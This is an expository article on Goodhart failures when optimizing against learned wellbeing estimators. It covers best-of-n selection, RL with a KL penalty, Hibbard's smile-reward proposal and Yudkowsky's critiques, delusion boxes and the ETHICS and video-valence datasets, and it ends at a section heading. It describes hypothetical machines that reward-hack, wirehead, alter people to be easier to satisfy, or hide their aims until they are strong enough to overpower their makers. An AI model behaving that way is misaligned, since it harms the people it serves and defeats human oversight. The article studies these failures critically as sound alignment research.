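# Optimizing content and actions against a learned wellbeing estimator

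## What a wellbeing estimator is and how optimizing against it can go wrong

A wellbeing estimator is a machine-learning model that takes a text, an image, a video or a description of a situation and returns a single number for how good the content or situation is for the person experiencing it. Researchers fit the model to human judgements, usually quick ones about how pleasant something feels. It can then score millions of items that nobody has rated.

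Video recommenders often rank by engagement and watch time, which are easy to log. But Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) point out in *How Would The Viewer Feel?* that a system can increase engagement while its users are unhappy, since content that provokes envy or anger holds attention very well. A wellbeing estimator is appealing partly because it might replace these measures with what looks like a better target.

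But optimizing for the estimator's score can go wrong in two ways. The score can differ from what people actually feel, because the model matches its raters' judgments imperfectly. What people feel in the moment can also differ from how well their lives go, and this would be a problem even if the model matched its raters perfectly.

### Fitting the number to judgements

The estimator is a function f from inputs to real numbers. A simple early case comes from ETHICS, a set of tests of moral knowledge. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it. For one part of ETHICS, workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, taking the viewpoint of a typical person from the United States. Other workers re-ranked the scenarios, and the researchers removed sets that produced substantial disagreement.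 The result was about 23,000 pairs. In one pair, the first scenario has someone bite into an apple that looked sweet and find it sour, and the second replaces the apple with a Tide pod, a capsule of laundry detergent.

Raters compare pairs so that they don't have to give each item a score. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained language models on human choices in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* and found early on that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. Mazeika and colleagues likewise preferred rankings to rating scales for their video estimator because rankings vary less from one rater to the next.

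Training uses each judgement to adjust the difference between two scores. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so one can treat σ(f(better) − f(worse)) as the model's probability that a rater picks the better item. The loss for the pair is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which falls towards zero as the probability approaches 1.

Suppose an untrained model scores the apple 0.2 and the detergent 0.5. The difference is −0.3, the sigmoid of which gives a probability of 0.43 and a loss of 0.85. Training on this pair raises the apple's score and lowers the detergent's, each in proportion to 1 − 0.43 = 0.57. If the two scores could move freely, one full step of that size would put the apple at 0.77 and the detergent at −0.07, raising the probability to 0.70. Once the apple leads by 3 points, the probability is 0.95 and the pair barely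 changes the scores. In a real network, the scores can't move freely because training changes weights that all inputs share. Those shared weights also let the model score scenarios that weren't in its training data.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. A score of 2 therefore doesn't mean two units of happiness, and a score of zero doesn't mark the border between good and bad experiences.

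### What the number can stand for

People have long disagreed about what wellbeing is. It might be only pleasant feeling. It might be getting what one prefers, whether or not this produces any feeling. Or it might be a life that goes well over years, with health, friends and accomplishments, regardless of how any given moment feels.

A pleasantness rating directly concerns how someone feels. It reflects their preferences only to the extent that they prefer what feels pleasant, and it carries very little information about the coming years of their life. Hendrycks and colleagues justify choosing pleasantness by the special influence of pleasure and pain on wellbeing, while Mazeika and colleagues treat valence, how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, as a measure of wellbeing. Even if feeling is all that matters, a single rating is an incomplete measure of wellbeing because it covers only one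 moment of a life. The ETHICS ratings are less direct still, since they are guesses about how an imagined person would feel.

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper arguing that chatbot makers should offer a mode built for long-term wellbeing, defines wellbeing by a person's longer-run functioning and life outcomes. Its examples show that wellbeing can differ from momentary pleasure in both directions. A woman in labour can be in great pain and extremely happy, and an athlete can suffer through a personal record with joy. Someone scrolling through social media while eating snacks may enjoy it but know that it does them no good. People also get used to things, so a short-term lift may leave no lasting change. The outcomes the researchers want to count, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal, appear days or weeks after a conversation ends, when nobody is collecting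 a rating.

### Reading the score and chasing it

If we average f's scores for ten thousand stories that people wrote without considering f, some scores will be too high and others too low, but the errors will mostly cancel as long as f has no overall bias. If we publish only the top-scoring story, the errors no longer cancel, because a story with an inflated score was more likely to reach the top.

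Auctions have the same problem. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, describes an item worth exactly $10 to every bidder, where each bids $10 plus or minus some random error. The bids are right on average, but the highest bidder wins and has probably overpaid. The entry uses U for the proxy (the measurable quantity standing in for the goal) and V for the true value. It argues that a strong optimizer of U will tend to find the places where U exceeds V, even if it has no ill will.

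The general warning is called Goodhart's law, after a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. The familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

How badly optimization goes wrong depends partly on how hard the process searches for high scores (its optimization pressure) and on its search method. Three methods matter most for wellbeing estimators.

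The mildest way to optimize against the estimator is best-of-n, in which a generator produces n candidates and the one the estimator scores highest is kept. The generator could have produced any of these outputs anyway, and none becomes more than n times as likely as before. Researchers measure the shift with the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability/old probability) over the outputs of the new process. It is measured in nats and is zero when nothing has changed. Many papers give the divergence of best-of-n as exactly ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. For instance, if a generator prints 0 or 1 with equal chance, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is close to correct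 for long texts, where the same output almost never comes up twice.

Gradient ascent changes the input directly. Since f is a neural network, a computer can calculate how a tiny change in each pixel of an image would affect the score, adjust all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeat. No generator keeps the result similar to something a person would make. Arbital's point about errors applies especially strongly here, because each step follows the estimator's slope even where the estimator is wrong. The result may be an adversarial input, which gets an extreme score but means nothing to a human.

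Reinforcement learning changes the system that produces the outputs. A policy, such as a chatbot, writes replies, the estimator scores them as a reward model, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Ziegler and colleagues subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With π for the policy's probability of a reply y and ρ for the starting model's, the reward becomes

R(y) = f(y) − β · ln(π(y)/ρ(y)).

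With β = 0.1, a reply that the policy has made twenty times as likely loses 0.3 points. On average, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence. The penalty is partly meant to keep the policy producing the kinds of text that the reward model can still score reliably. Without it, their policy began producing gibberish.

The smaller β is, the more training shifts probability toward high-scoring replies. The policy that maximizes this reward gives each reply a probability proportional to ρ(y) · e^(f(y)/β). A one-point lead in score therefore multiplies a reply's relative odds by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Best-of-1,000 can make a reply at most 1,000 times as likely as it was. Training has no such fixed limit, so a small enough β can make the top-scoring reply the usual one even if the starting model gave it once in a billion tries.

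### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

A Goodhart failure occurs when a proxy stops tracking its target because something is optimizing for the proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures by mechanism into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, building on Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

Noise in the estimator is enough to cause regressional failure. A score reflects both quality and error, so selecting for high scores selects for both. The highest-scoring bedtime story in a large collection is probably good, but it probably also has wording that happened to inflate its score. This problem affects any measure that isn't exact.

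Extremal failure occurs when the search leaves the range of scenarios in which the score and the goal were correlated. An estimator fitted to everyday scenarios may score a birthday with six friends above a birthday with two. Enough optimization could then lead to a birthday with far more friends than the flat can hold, a scenario no rater ever compared with another. This can happen because the fitted relationship was only a local approximation, or because the world works differently in extreme cases. *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates this with the human taste for sugar, which was correlated with good nutrition when sugar was scarce.

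In causal failure, someone changes the score without advancing the goal. People who feel well write cheerful diary entries, so an estimator based on diaries could track mood fairly accurately. A diary app that suggests cheerful phrases would raise the score without improving mood. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, this kind of failure doesn't occur when one only selects high-scoring cases instead of creating them, so searching existing diaries for a happy author avoids it.

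Adversarial failure requires another party with its own aims. If a video platform ranked uploads by predicted wellbeing, people who wanted views would learn what scores well and add it to their videos, for example by putting kittens in advertisements for diet pills. Manheim and Garrabrant classify as adversarial the (possibly legendary) case in colonial India where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

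*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional error doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection seems fair as history, but dropping the category would be a mistake for an estimator, because regressional error is the one failure that is always present. The scheme's terms are still in use. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which studies systems that earn reward in ways their designers didn't intend, classifies 2,243 recorded runs as extremal because they contain hollow implementations, meaning work that satisfies an automatic checker and little else.

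The likely failure also depends on the optimization method. Best-of-n selection over finished texts mostly favors texts whose scores are inflated by noise. Gradient ascent on pixels pushes images toward extreme inputs. A policy that talks to people can change them, which also makes causal failure possible.

### A thousand candidates with noisy scores

Regressional failure is simple to compute. Let true wellbeing V and error E be independent, each with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and let the score be U = V + E. This is a decent estimator, since it has no bias and its scores correlate with true wellbeing at 0.71.

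Suppose someone generates 1,000 items and keeps the one with the highest U. Variances of independent quantities add, so U has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, according to a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024), so the winning score averages 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.6. V and E have the same distribution and U is their sum, so the best estimate of each, given only U, is half of U. The winner's true wellbeing, V, therefore averages about 2.3.

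| Candidates (n) | Average score of the winner | Average true wellbeing of the winner | Upper bound on KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 12.8 |

Selection helps, since an item picked at random averages 0 and a true value of 2.3 lies in roughly the top one per cent. A perfect estimator would have found an item worth 3.24. But reporting the selected item's score as the wellbeing achieved overstates the gain twofold, at every n. If noise is the only problem, *Goodhart Taxonomy* advises still choosing the item with the highest score but expecting a true value below its score.

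Majka and El-Mhamdi call this situation benign. In their Gaussian model, the goal keeps rising with the proxy even though the two become less correlated among the selected items. In the example here, the correlation drops from 0.71 over all items to about 0.25 among those scoring above 4.6, so the score is a poor guide to which of the top-scoring items is better. Their guarantee assumes that true value varies more than error does. Otherwise, large errors that run against the goal could reverse the result. The result is also quite different when errors are occasionally enormous.

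The example also understates the problem by assuming that every item's score is equally noisy. *how much do you believe your results*, a post that does the same arithmetic for medical trials, adds a batch whose noise has a standard deviation of 3. The total variance in that batch is 1 + 9 = 10, so on average only a tenth of a measured score is real. If 1,000 such items are added to the original 1,000, the best noisy item scores about 10.2 but has a true value of about 1.0. It beats the best ordinary item, which scores about 4.6 and has a true value of about 2.3, nearly every time. Doubling the pool therefore cuts the true value of the selected item by more than half. Shrinking each score by its reliability before comparing would fix this, provided the reliabilities are known. Unequal noise matters for wellbeing estimators because their errors are likely to be largest on unfamiliar inputs,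 and a wide search finds many of those.

Optimizing a proxy can cause harm even when the proxy is free of noise, if it leaves out something of value. The philosopher Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Let x be happiness and y be beauty. True value is x + y, but the proxy counts only x. Limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y stay at or below 20. True value is highest when x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of 6.64.

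Suppose happiness (x) and beauty (y) both start at 2, for a total of 4, and optimization raises x while leaving y alone for as long as possible. Happiness can rise to 4 without reducing beauty, which brings the total to 6. Resources then run out, and any further gain in x has to come from y. By the time y reaches 0, x has risen only to about 4.25, so the last quarter-point of happiness has used up two points of beauty. This last stretch, where the proxy (x) keeps rising while the true objective (x + y) falls, is called overoptimization. If x is pleasant feeling and y is everything a momentary rating misses, optimizing against an estimator that predicts feelings perfectly could still leave people worse off in the same way.

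Whether they end up worse off depends on where they start. If they start at 2 and 2, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, but if they start at 3 and 3, it falls below 6. Neth's general condition for a net loss is that the world already contains some of a thing the proxy ignores, and that every attainable state with that thing at its minimum would be worse than the present one.

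## A proposal to reward machines for human smiles, and the dispute over it

Almost two decades before ETHICS, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed building a wellbeing estimator into the motives of future machines. In a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) predicted that people would build machines far more intelligent than themselves within about a hundred years. He did not want to restrain them with rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and he worried that such a machine would act like a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. A learning machine needs values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others, so he thought designers should get those values right.

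In the proposal, simple machines first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers then hard-wire the result into a more capable machine, so that human happiness positively reinforces its behaviour and unhappiness negatively reinforces it. The recognizer is a wellbeing estimator that serves as a reward model, and the capable machine is the policy. Hibbard added that the machine could learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and use those predictions as values.

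Hibbard warned from the start against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness. If four people rate their happiness at 8 and a fifth at 3, the average is 7, and the death of the fifth person raises it to 8. He took as his example a mother who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it.

### Drugs, mannequins and smiley-faces

In a May 2003 mailing-list post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, challenged supporters of AI regulation to name one enforceable rule that would make advanced AI safer. Hibbard (2003) offered a draft rule requiring any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps 10^15 operations per second, to start with human happiness as its only reinforcement value. An algorithm trained by experts in human behaviour would recognize happiness in faces, voices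 and body language.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that "euphoride", an imaginary euphoria drug, would satisfy this definition, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work properly until it had the physical power to replace people with mannequins and expected to win the resulting fight.

The two examples show different problems. The mannequins feel nothing, so the score they produce doesn't reflect anyone's feelings. People on the drug may feel wonderful, but the problem is what happens to the rest of their lives.

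Hibbard answered the next day that a system chasing immediate rewards isn't intelligent. An intelligent machine, he argued, uses a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its behaviour. That model would equate happiness with things such as family, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger, drug addiction and the like. He compared the machine to a baby, whose love for its mother starts with warmth and milk and grows into something much richer. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice motivated him, but that he had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

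The comparison is partly circular. Hibbard cared about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, but the draft rule rewarded the machine only for the recognizer's output.

Yudkowsky (2008) replaced the mannequins with smiley-faces in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, having circulated a draft of the chapter in 2006. He imagined a neural network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, and asked whether it would put a tiny picture of a smiley-face in the same class as a smiling person. He also asked whether a superintelligent machine with that network as its values would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley-faces.

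### The argument, premise by premise

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* gives the fullest version of the objection. It opens with a well-known story about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. A neural network learned from 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without, then classified another 100 correctly. In the Pentagon's tests, it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky never found an original source for the story and says it may not be true, but it illustrates his first premise, that a set of training examples fits many concepts equally well.

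The premise can be made exact for black-and-white images of two by two pixels. There are 2^4 = 16 such images and 2^16 = 65,536 ways to sort them into "smile" and "not smile". If someone labels ten of the images, 2^6 = 64 of those ways still fit the labels, and exactly half of the 64 put any given unlabelled image under "smile". Even after fifteen labels, two ways remain, and they disagree about the last image.

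Yudkowsky counts 2^65,536 possible images of 256 by 256 pixels and 2^(2^65,536) concepts that could sort them, so no collection of photographs could narrow the choice to one concept. How a network classifies a new image therefore depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to settle on some concepts that fit the photographs over others.

The second premise is that concepts that agree on the training data can disagree on other cases. In Yudkowsky's example, the training set has three smiles as positive cases, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. Both "smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit every label. They disagree only when the machine encounters a molecular smiley-face. People reject that case immediately, but he argues that they do so because they know what they want the machine to do. Someone sorting artworks, by contrast, might readily say that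 the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though it is a painting.

Sometimes the labels can't contain the answer. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece wouldn't settle whether switching it off was murder, because nobody there had to consider such a case.

The third premise is that a powerful optimizer will end up in cases where the concepts disagree. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explains this using the number of human-shaped objects that look happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. In ordinary life nearly all these objects are people, so average size and worth barely vary. But the score depends only on the number, which is highest when each object is as small and takes as few resources to make as possible. The happy-looking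 objects that take the fewest resources have little moral worth. Soares expects them to be animatronic figures rather than the smiley-faces Yudkowsky describes.

A machine could be rewarded for making smiling figures even if its recognizer distinguishes them from people. Suppose the recognizer gives a smiling person 0.99 and a one-gram smiling figure only 0.10, and the machine maximizes the total. Sixty kilograms of material could make 60,000 figures, which together score 6,000. If the machine maximizes the average instead, adding figures lowers the score. By 2006 Hibbard was asking critics to assume a rule of this kind, one that gives no reward for just increasing the number of people. Such a rule removes the incentive to add figures, though an average could still reward replacing people with anything that scores higher.

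Yudkowsky (2006) argued that correction during training may come too late. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smiley-faces, so nobody gets the chance to label them as wrong. Once it can make them, it can make so many that they outweigh its makers' frowns in its reward.

### What Hibbard answered

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the smiley-face scenario contradictory because its machine is intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley-face from a human face, which even simple neural networks can learn to do. He also thought the tank story was irrelevant, because he had never proposed using a network like the one it describes.

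This answer is better than its critics sometimes acknowledge. If inductive bias determines how a system handles new cases, a system that can build molecular machinery must have a very good inductive bias. A machine that generalized as badly as the tank network would also get its physics wrong, so it would never reach the rest of the galaxy.

Hibbard's second reply was that recognition would keep changing. In June 2006 he complained that Yudkowsky was criticizing an idea he had already replaced. His 2004 design had two interacting learning processes. The first learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and is reinforced when the people it currently recognizes as human agree with it. The second learns how to act, and is reinforced by happiness as the first process recognizes it. Two days after his complaint, Hibbard explicitly rejected hard-wired recognition. On 15 June he argued that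 people agree widely about classifications, that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to do the same, and that there is a very clear consensus that a tiny smiley-face is not a human. Disagreement would remain on ambiguous cases, as it does among people.

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) had also changed what the machine should recognize, from immediate pleasure to long-term life satisfaction. He cited the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's paradox of hedonism, which holds that people who strive for immediate pleasure don't find happiness. The machine would give heavy weight to later rewards, so that it had no reason to please people now and make them miserable later. It would also keep counting dead people, at the lowest possible happiness, so that killing an unhappy person could never improve its score.

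Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, thought none of this ruled out a machine that finds people's pleasure centres and leaves them switched on. Powell thought that leaving on the pleasure centres, or the "satisfaction centers", simply is long-term life satisfaction. Hibbard replied that most people wouldn't recognize it as that. They recognize life satisfaction in people who are active, have love in their lives, do meaningful work and enjoy curious conversation, and the machine would recognize it the same way. Powell also objected that the machine would pursue only what makes people happy, not what they say they want. Hibbard answered that people express their emotions in what they say and in how they live.

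Hibbard seems to have the stronger argument about crude stimulation. Someone lying in bed in permanent bliss doesn't live as satisfied people do, and an estimator trained on whole lives could detect the difference. The outcome is less clear for subtler changes. A machine might alter people so that they stay busy and sociable and sincerely report being satisfied with almost anything, and they would then show every sign that Hibbard listed.

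### Telling things apart and valuing them

Yudkowsky replied to the charge of contradiction that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. A computer can tell two photographs apart by checking whether their pixels are equal. Classifying them as good or bad examples requires more, because a picture's pixels don't include a label marking it as good. A superintelligent machine would know that a smiley-face isn't a person, but it might still value both.

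Soares draws a comparison with human evolution. People understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. Knowing what evolution selected for didn't make them adopt it as their own goal.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, criticized the smiley-face example in the comments on *Magical Categories*. He argued that intelligence requires reliable abstractions, so a superintelligent machine would never fill the world with happy faces by mistaking them for happy people. But he agreed that it could do so if happy faces were its goal.

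The same disagreement came up again in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* of 2012. Hibbard said that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence is intelligent enough to learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's director, largely agreed but replied that "capability does not imply motivation."

Hibbard's 2004 design motivates the machine to classify as people do by rewarding it for doing so. This improves on the 2001 version because people can keep correcting the recognizer. But the machine then has to recognize human agreement too, so the design has to exclude Yudkowsky's counterpart to the smiley-face, a tiny molecular speaker chirping "Yes! Good job!" Consensus would settle the matter if the machine already took "consensus" to mean the considered agreement of real people, but the machine learns who counts as a person through the same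 process that their agreement is supposed to correct.

### The error Hibbard admitted

Hibbard eventually gave up the proposal for a different reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that the machine would maximize its reinforcement by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument and called it moot. Soares later cited this note as an admission that the machine would build animatronic figures, but Hibbard didn't admit that in it.

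By then Hibbard was working on a more formal approach. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) starts from a problem Ring and Orseau had described, in which a machine can use a "delusion box" to alter its own observations. For instance, a machine rewarded for the smiles its cameras record could show the cameras recordings of smiles.

Suppose the box gives a constant reward of 1, honest behaviour gives r on average, and the machine assigns probability P to the box existing. Trying to use the box has an expected reward of at least P. Leaving it alone has an expected reward of at most rP + (1 − P), since the honest reward can't exceed 1 even if there is no box. Trying the box therefore has the higher expected reward whenever P is above 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.8, the threshold is about 83 per cent, and the machine can become more certain by exploring.

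Hibbard's solution was to compute utility from a learned model of the world. He gave the example of his dogs, which he couldn't see as he wrote but believed were resting in the kitchen, and so judged to be reasonably happy. Someone who cares about the dogs has no reason to fool himself with a film of happy dogs, because the film wouldn't change what he believes about their condition.

The paper demonstrates this with examples but offers no general proof. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a utility function over a machine's internal state that strongly favours self-delusion, and concludes that using such functions does not guarantee that a machine will avoid it. In a footnote, Hibbard objects that his own functions are different in spirit.

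Even where the approach works, it only addresses false observations, and a machine that filled the galaxy with smiling dolls would be observing them accurately. The designer still has to specify what "happy human" refers to in a model that the machine hasn't learned yet. Hibbard suggested doing this with descriptions, images and sounds that the machine would match to structures in its model, which brings back the question of which structures fit the examples.

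Hibbard's paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, also from 2012, replaced the 2001 proposal. A first system learns a model of the world, including a model of each person's values, without acting in the world. A second system then acts, scoring each possible future by asking the modelled people to rate it from 0 to 1.

The machine's choice of future depends on which version of a person does the rating. Suppose one future improves Anna's life and leaves her values alone, and she would rate it 0.7 both today and in that future. In another, the machine alters Anna until she is delighted with an empty room. The altered Anna rates that future 1.0, while today's Anna would rate it 0.1. If the future Anna does the rating, the machine gets a higher rating by altering her. Hibbard therefore has the model of today's person explore a simulation of the future and rate it by today's values. He also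 fixes the list of people in advance, so that the machine gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please.

This removes the incentive he had acknowledged, at least within the mathematics. But today's Anna is herself a learned model, and the machine searches for futures that this model rates highly, including any it overrates. People's values can also change for good reasons, so Hibbard suggested relearning the models periodically. Hibbard (2019) compared this design with Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and warned against using AI to engineer people's preferences. He still thought it an interesting question how people today would value futures in which their values had changed.

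### Which premises survive a better recognizer

A better recognizer probably wouldn't mistake a smiley-face for a human smile. One commenter on *Magical Categories* called the smiley-face one of the stupidest possible examples and suggested that Yudkowsky use a drug in the water supply instead. Designers could now label any number of drawings and dolls as negative cases, so Hibbard was right that the example depends on a poor implementation. But labels only cover cases that somebody has thought of. Soares argues that if designers rule out animatronic figures, the system may drug people, and if they rule out drugs, it may manipulate the brain's pleasure centres directly.

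The first premise holds for any recognizer trained on a finite set of examples, but how much it matters depends on the recognizer's inductive bias. Hibbard's argument from intelligence works much better for facts than for values. A machine with a mistaken idea of physics will make wrong predictions and can learn from them. But if it draws the boundary of "happiness" in the wrong place, its predictions may all still be correct. Only people can tell it about that mistake, and its reward has to be designed to take their objections into account.

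More and better examples weaken the second premise but don't remove it. They narrow the range of cases in which concepts that fit the examples give different results. But they can't settle cases for which people don't yet have an answer, and a capable machine could create many of these.

The third premise depends more on the search than on the recognizer. Someone who uses a smile detector to pick the best of ten holiday photographs will not end up with a molecular smiley-face. The danger is greater with gradient ascent, and researchers have already produced noise images that score high on a wellbeing measure. Whether a much more accurate estimator is safe therefore depends on how far the optimization can move from the cases where people checked the estimator.

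Accuracy alone wouldn't make the 2001 proposal work. Yudkowsky points out that a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile could still fix people's faces in permanent smiles. This is causal failure, since smiles are normally only an effect of happiness. An estimator that measured life satisfaction directly and perfectly would avoid that problem, but it would still reward the machine for making people easier to satisfy. The altered people really would be satisfied, so there would be no error in the estimate for more training data to correct.

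## Models that score how pleasant a scenario or a video is

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about a hypothetical estimator. Researchers later trained real ones, on short texts in 2020 and on short videos in 2022, and measured how often the models' outputs matched people's judgments. These models predict people's reactions from what happens in the scenario or video, whereas Hibbard's recognizer would have detected happiness in the faces of people who were already reacting.

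### Ranking everyday scenarios

The pleasantness pairs in ETHICS came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Some sets of scenarios share a first sentence, so that a model can't rank them by topic alone. In one pair about a first date, the mother insists on text messages during the date in the better version and on coming along in the worse one. Hendrycks and colleagues kept a set if a majority of the seven workers who re-ranked it agreed with every comparison between neighbouring scenarios.

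They then made two test sets, one normal and one hard. To find hard examples, they trained two small language models on four fifths of the candidates, measured the loss on the remaining fifth, and repeated this with five different splits. They put the examples with the highest average loss in the hard test set. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly.

| Model | Normal test | Hard test |
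|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Averaged word vectors | 67.9 | 42.6 |
| BERT-base | 73.4 | 44.9 |
| GPT-3, shown a few examples | 73.7 | 64.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.5 | 62.9 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9 | 67.4 |

Two of these models do worse than guessing on the hard test. This is less strange than it looks, because the hard test consists of examples that similar models got wrong, and one of the two filtering models was a compressed version of BERT. The hard score therefore doesn't estimate how often a model errs on ordinary scenarios. It is more useful as a warning about optimization. Selecting inputs against one model was enough to take a related model from 73 per cent to 45. (A search for high scores would look for overrated inputs instead of misranked ones.)

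The individual scores contain some odd mistakes. RoBERTa-large gave 15.2 to winning $100,000, 14.9 to winning $101,000 and 11.5 to winning $101,101. Under the sigmoid formula, the 3.7-point gap between the first and last scores gives a predicted probability of about 98 per cent that a rater would prefer the smallest prize to the largest. The model gave a half-full cup 0.2 and a half-empty one −1.7. It gave −10.9 to seeing one starving child but −7.8 to seeing lots of starving people, and it scored the death of everyone on Earth higher than a severe car accident.

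Saving a million lives scored 9.3, well below winning $100,000. This may not be an error, since the ranking reflects only how pleasant the scenario is for the person in it, and winning the lottery may well be more pleasant. An optimizer that used this score to choose between the two would pick the lottery however accurate the model was.

### Ranking short videos

Mazeika and colleagues collected videos from Instagram hashtags such as "calmingvideos" and "failvideo", and from Reddit forums such as "aww" and "CatastrophicFailure". Their first dataset, Video Cognitive Empathy (VCE), has 61,046 videos. About 13 people watched each one, chose which of 27 emotions it made them feel, and rated the strength of each from 1 to 10. Most internet videos are at least slightly amusing, so anyone who chose amusement had to choose a second emotion.

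The second dataset, Video to Valence (V2V), ranks 26,670 of the same videos by pleasantness. The researchers asked raters which of two videos *other* workers would find more pleasant, and told them to use their own view if they were uncertain. Like the ETHICS rankings, these are partly guesses about other people. Six raters judged each pair, and three more judged it if the first six mostly agreed. The researchers kept the pair only if at least 8 of the 9 chose the same video.

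They chose many of the pairs because people had reported very different emotions for the two items, while existing models predicted fairly similar ones. This made the comparisons clear to people but difficult for a model.

The best estimator was STAM, a network that takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a video and returns one score. The researchers trained it on pairs of videos, with the same loss as the ETHICS model. It put 86.7 per cent of test pairs in the right order, against 50 per cent for guessing. Most of that improvement came from earlier training on Kinetics, a collection of clips of human actions. Without that training, the same network ordered 63.4 per cent of pairs correctly.

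STAM put lists of three or four videos in exactly the right order 44.6 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for guessing. This is worse than its accuracy on pairs would suggest. A list of four has three neighbouring comparisons, so if each were wrong 13.3 per cent of the time, as with pairs, at most 40 per cent of lists could contain a mistake, but about 55 per cent did. The comparisons inside lists must therefore be harder than the average pair, perhaps because the videos are closer in pleasantness. Someone who uses the estimator to choose the best of many good videos will mostly face close comparisons like these.

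The researchers also tried to predict the V2V rankings from the emotions people had reported in VCE, without using the videos. Joy alone correctly predicted 51 per cent of pairs, which is close to chance, while all 27 emotions together predicted 89.6 per cent. A mountain view can be very pleasant without making anyone joyful, so a designer who used reported joy as the proxy would have got a nearly useless ranking. The 89.6 per cent may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had picked many of the pairs for having very different reported emotions.

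### What the training data leave out

Sound is the most obvious omission. Mazeika and colleagues removed it so that models would respond to what happens in a video and not to a sad soundtrack. Raters could mark a video as invalid if it made no sense without its audio.

V2V also leaves out most comparisons that people disagree about. Suppose raters judge independently and 80 per cent of people prefer the first of two videos. The chance that at least 8 of 9 raters choose it is 0.8⁹ + 9 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2, or about 44 per cent, so V2V would more likely than not exclude the pair. It would keep an evenly divided pair about 4 per cent of the time. The reported accuracy of 86.7 per cent therefore applies to comparisons that people find easy.

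The videos last about 14 seconds on average, and raters judged each one as a whole. They were not asked how they felt an hour later or how they would feel after fifty more videos of the same kind.

A pool of 400 people, mostly from the United States, rated the videos in the video datasets. ETHICS used English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. A model trained on these answers may be quite wrong about how pleasant people elsewhere find food, religious ceremonies or public displays of affection.

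Finally, the data contain nothing about the viewer's life. A funny video might be good for someone resting after work and bad for someone with an exam in the morning, but V2V ranks it the same for both. The dataset also has no measure of real wellbeing to check the ranking against, beyond the raters' own judgements.

Mazeika and colleagues discourage people from deploying models trained on the datasets, because the annotations don't represent individuals or a broad range of cultures. They also oppose using such models' predictions for persuasion or addictive recommendations.

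### What a search for the highest score would favour

Mazeika and colleagues don't optimize anything against their estimator in the paper or its supplement, so the consequences below are inferences from the data and the network's design.

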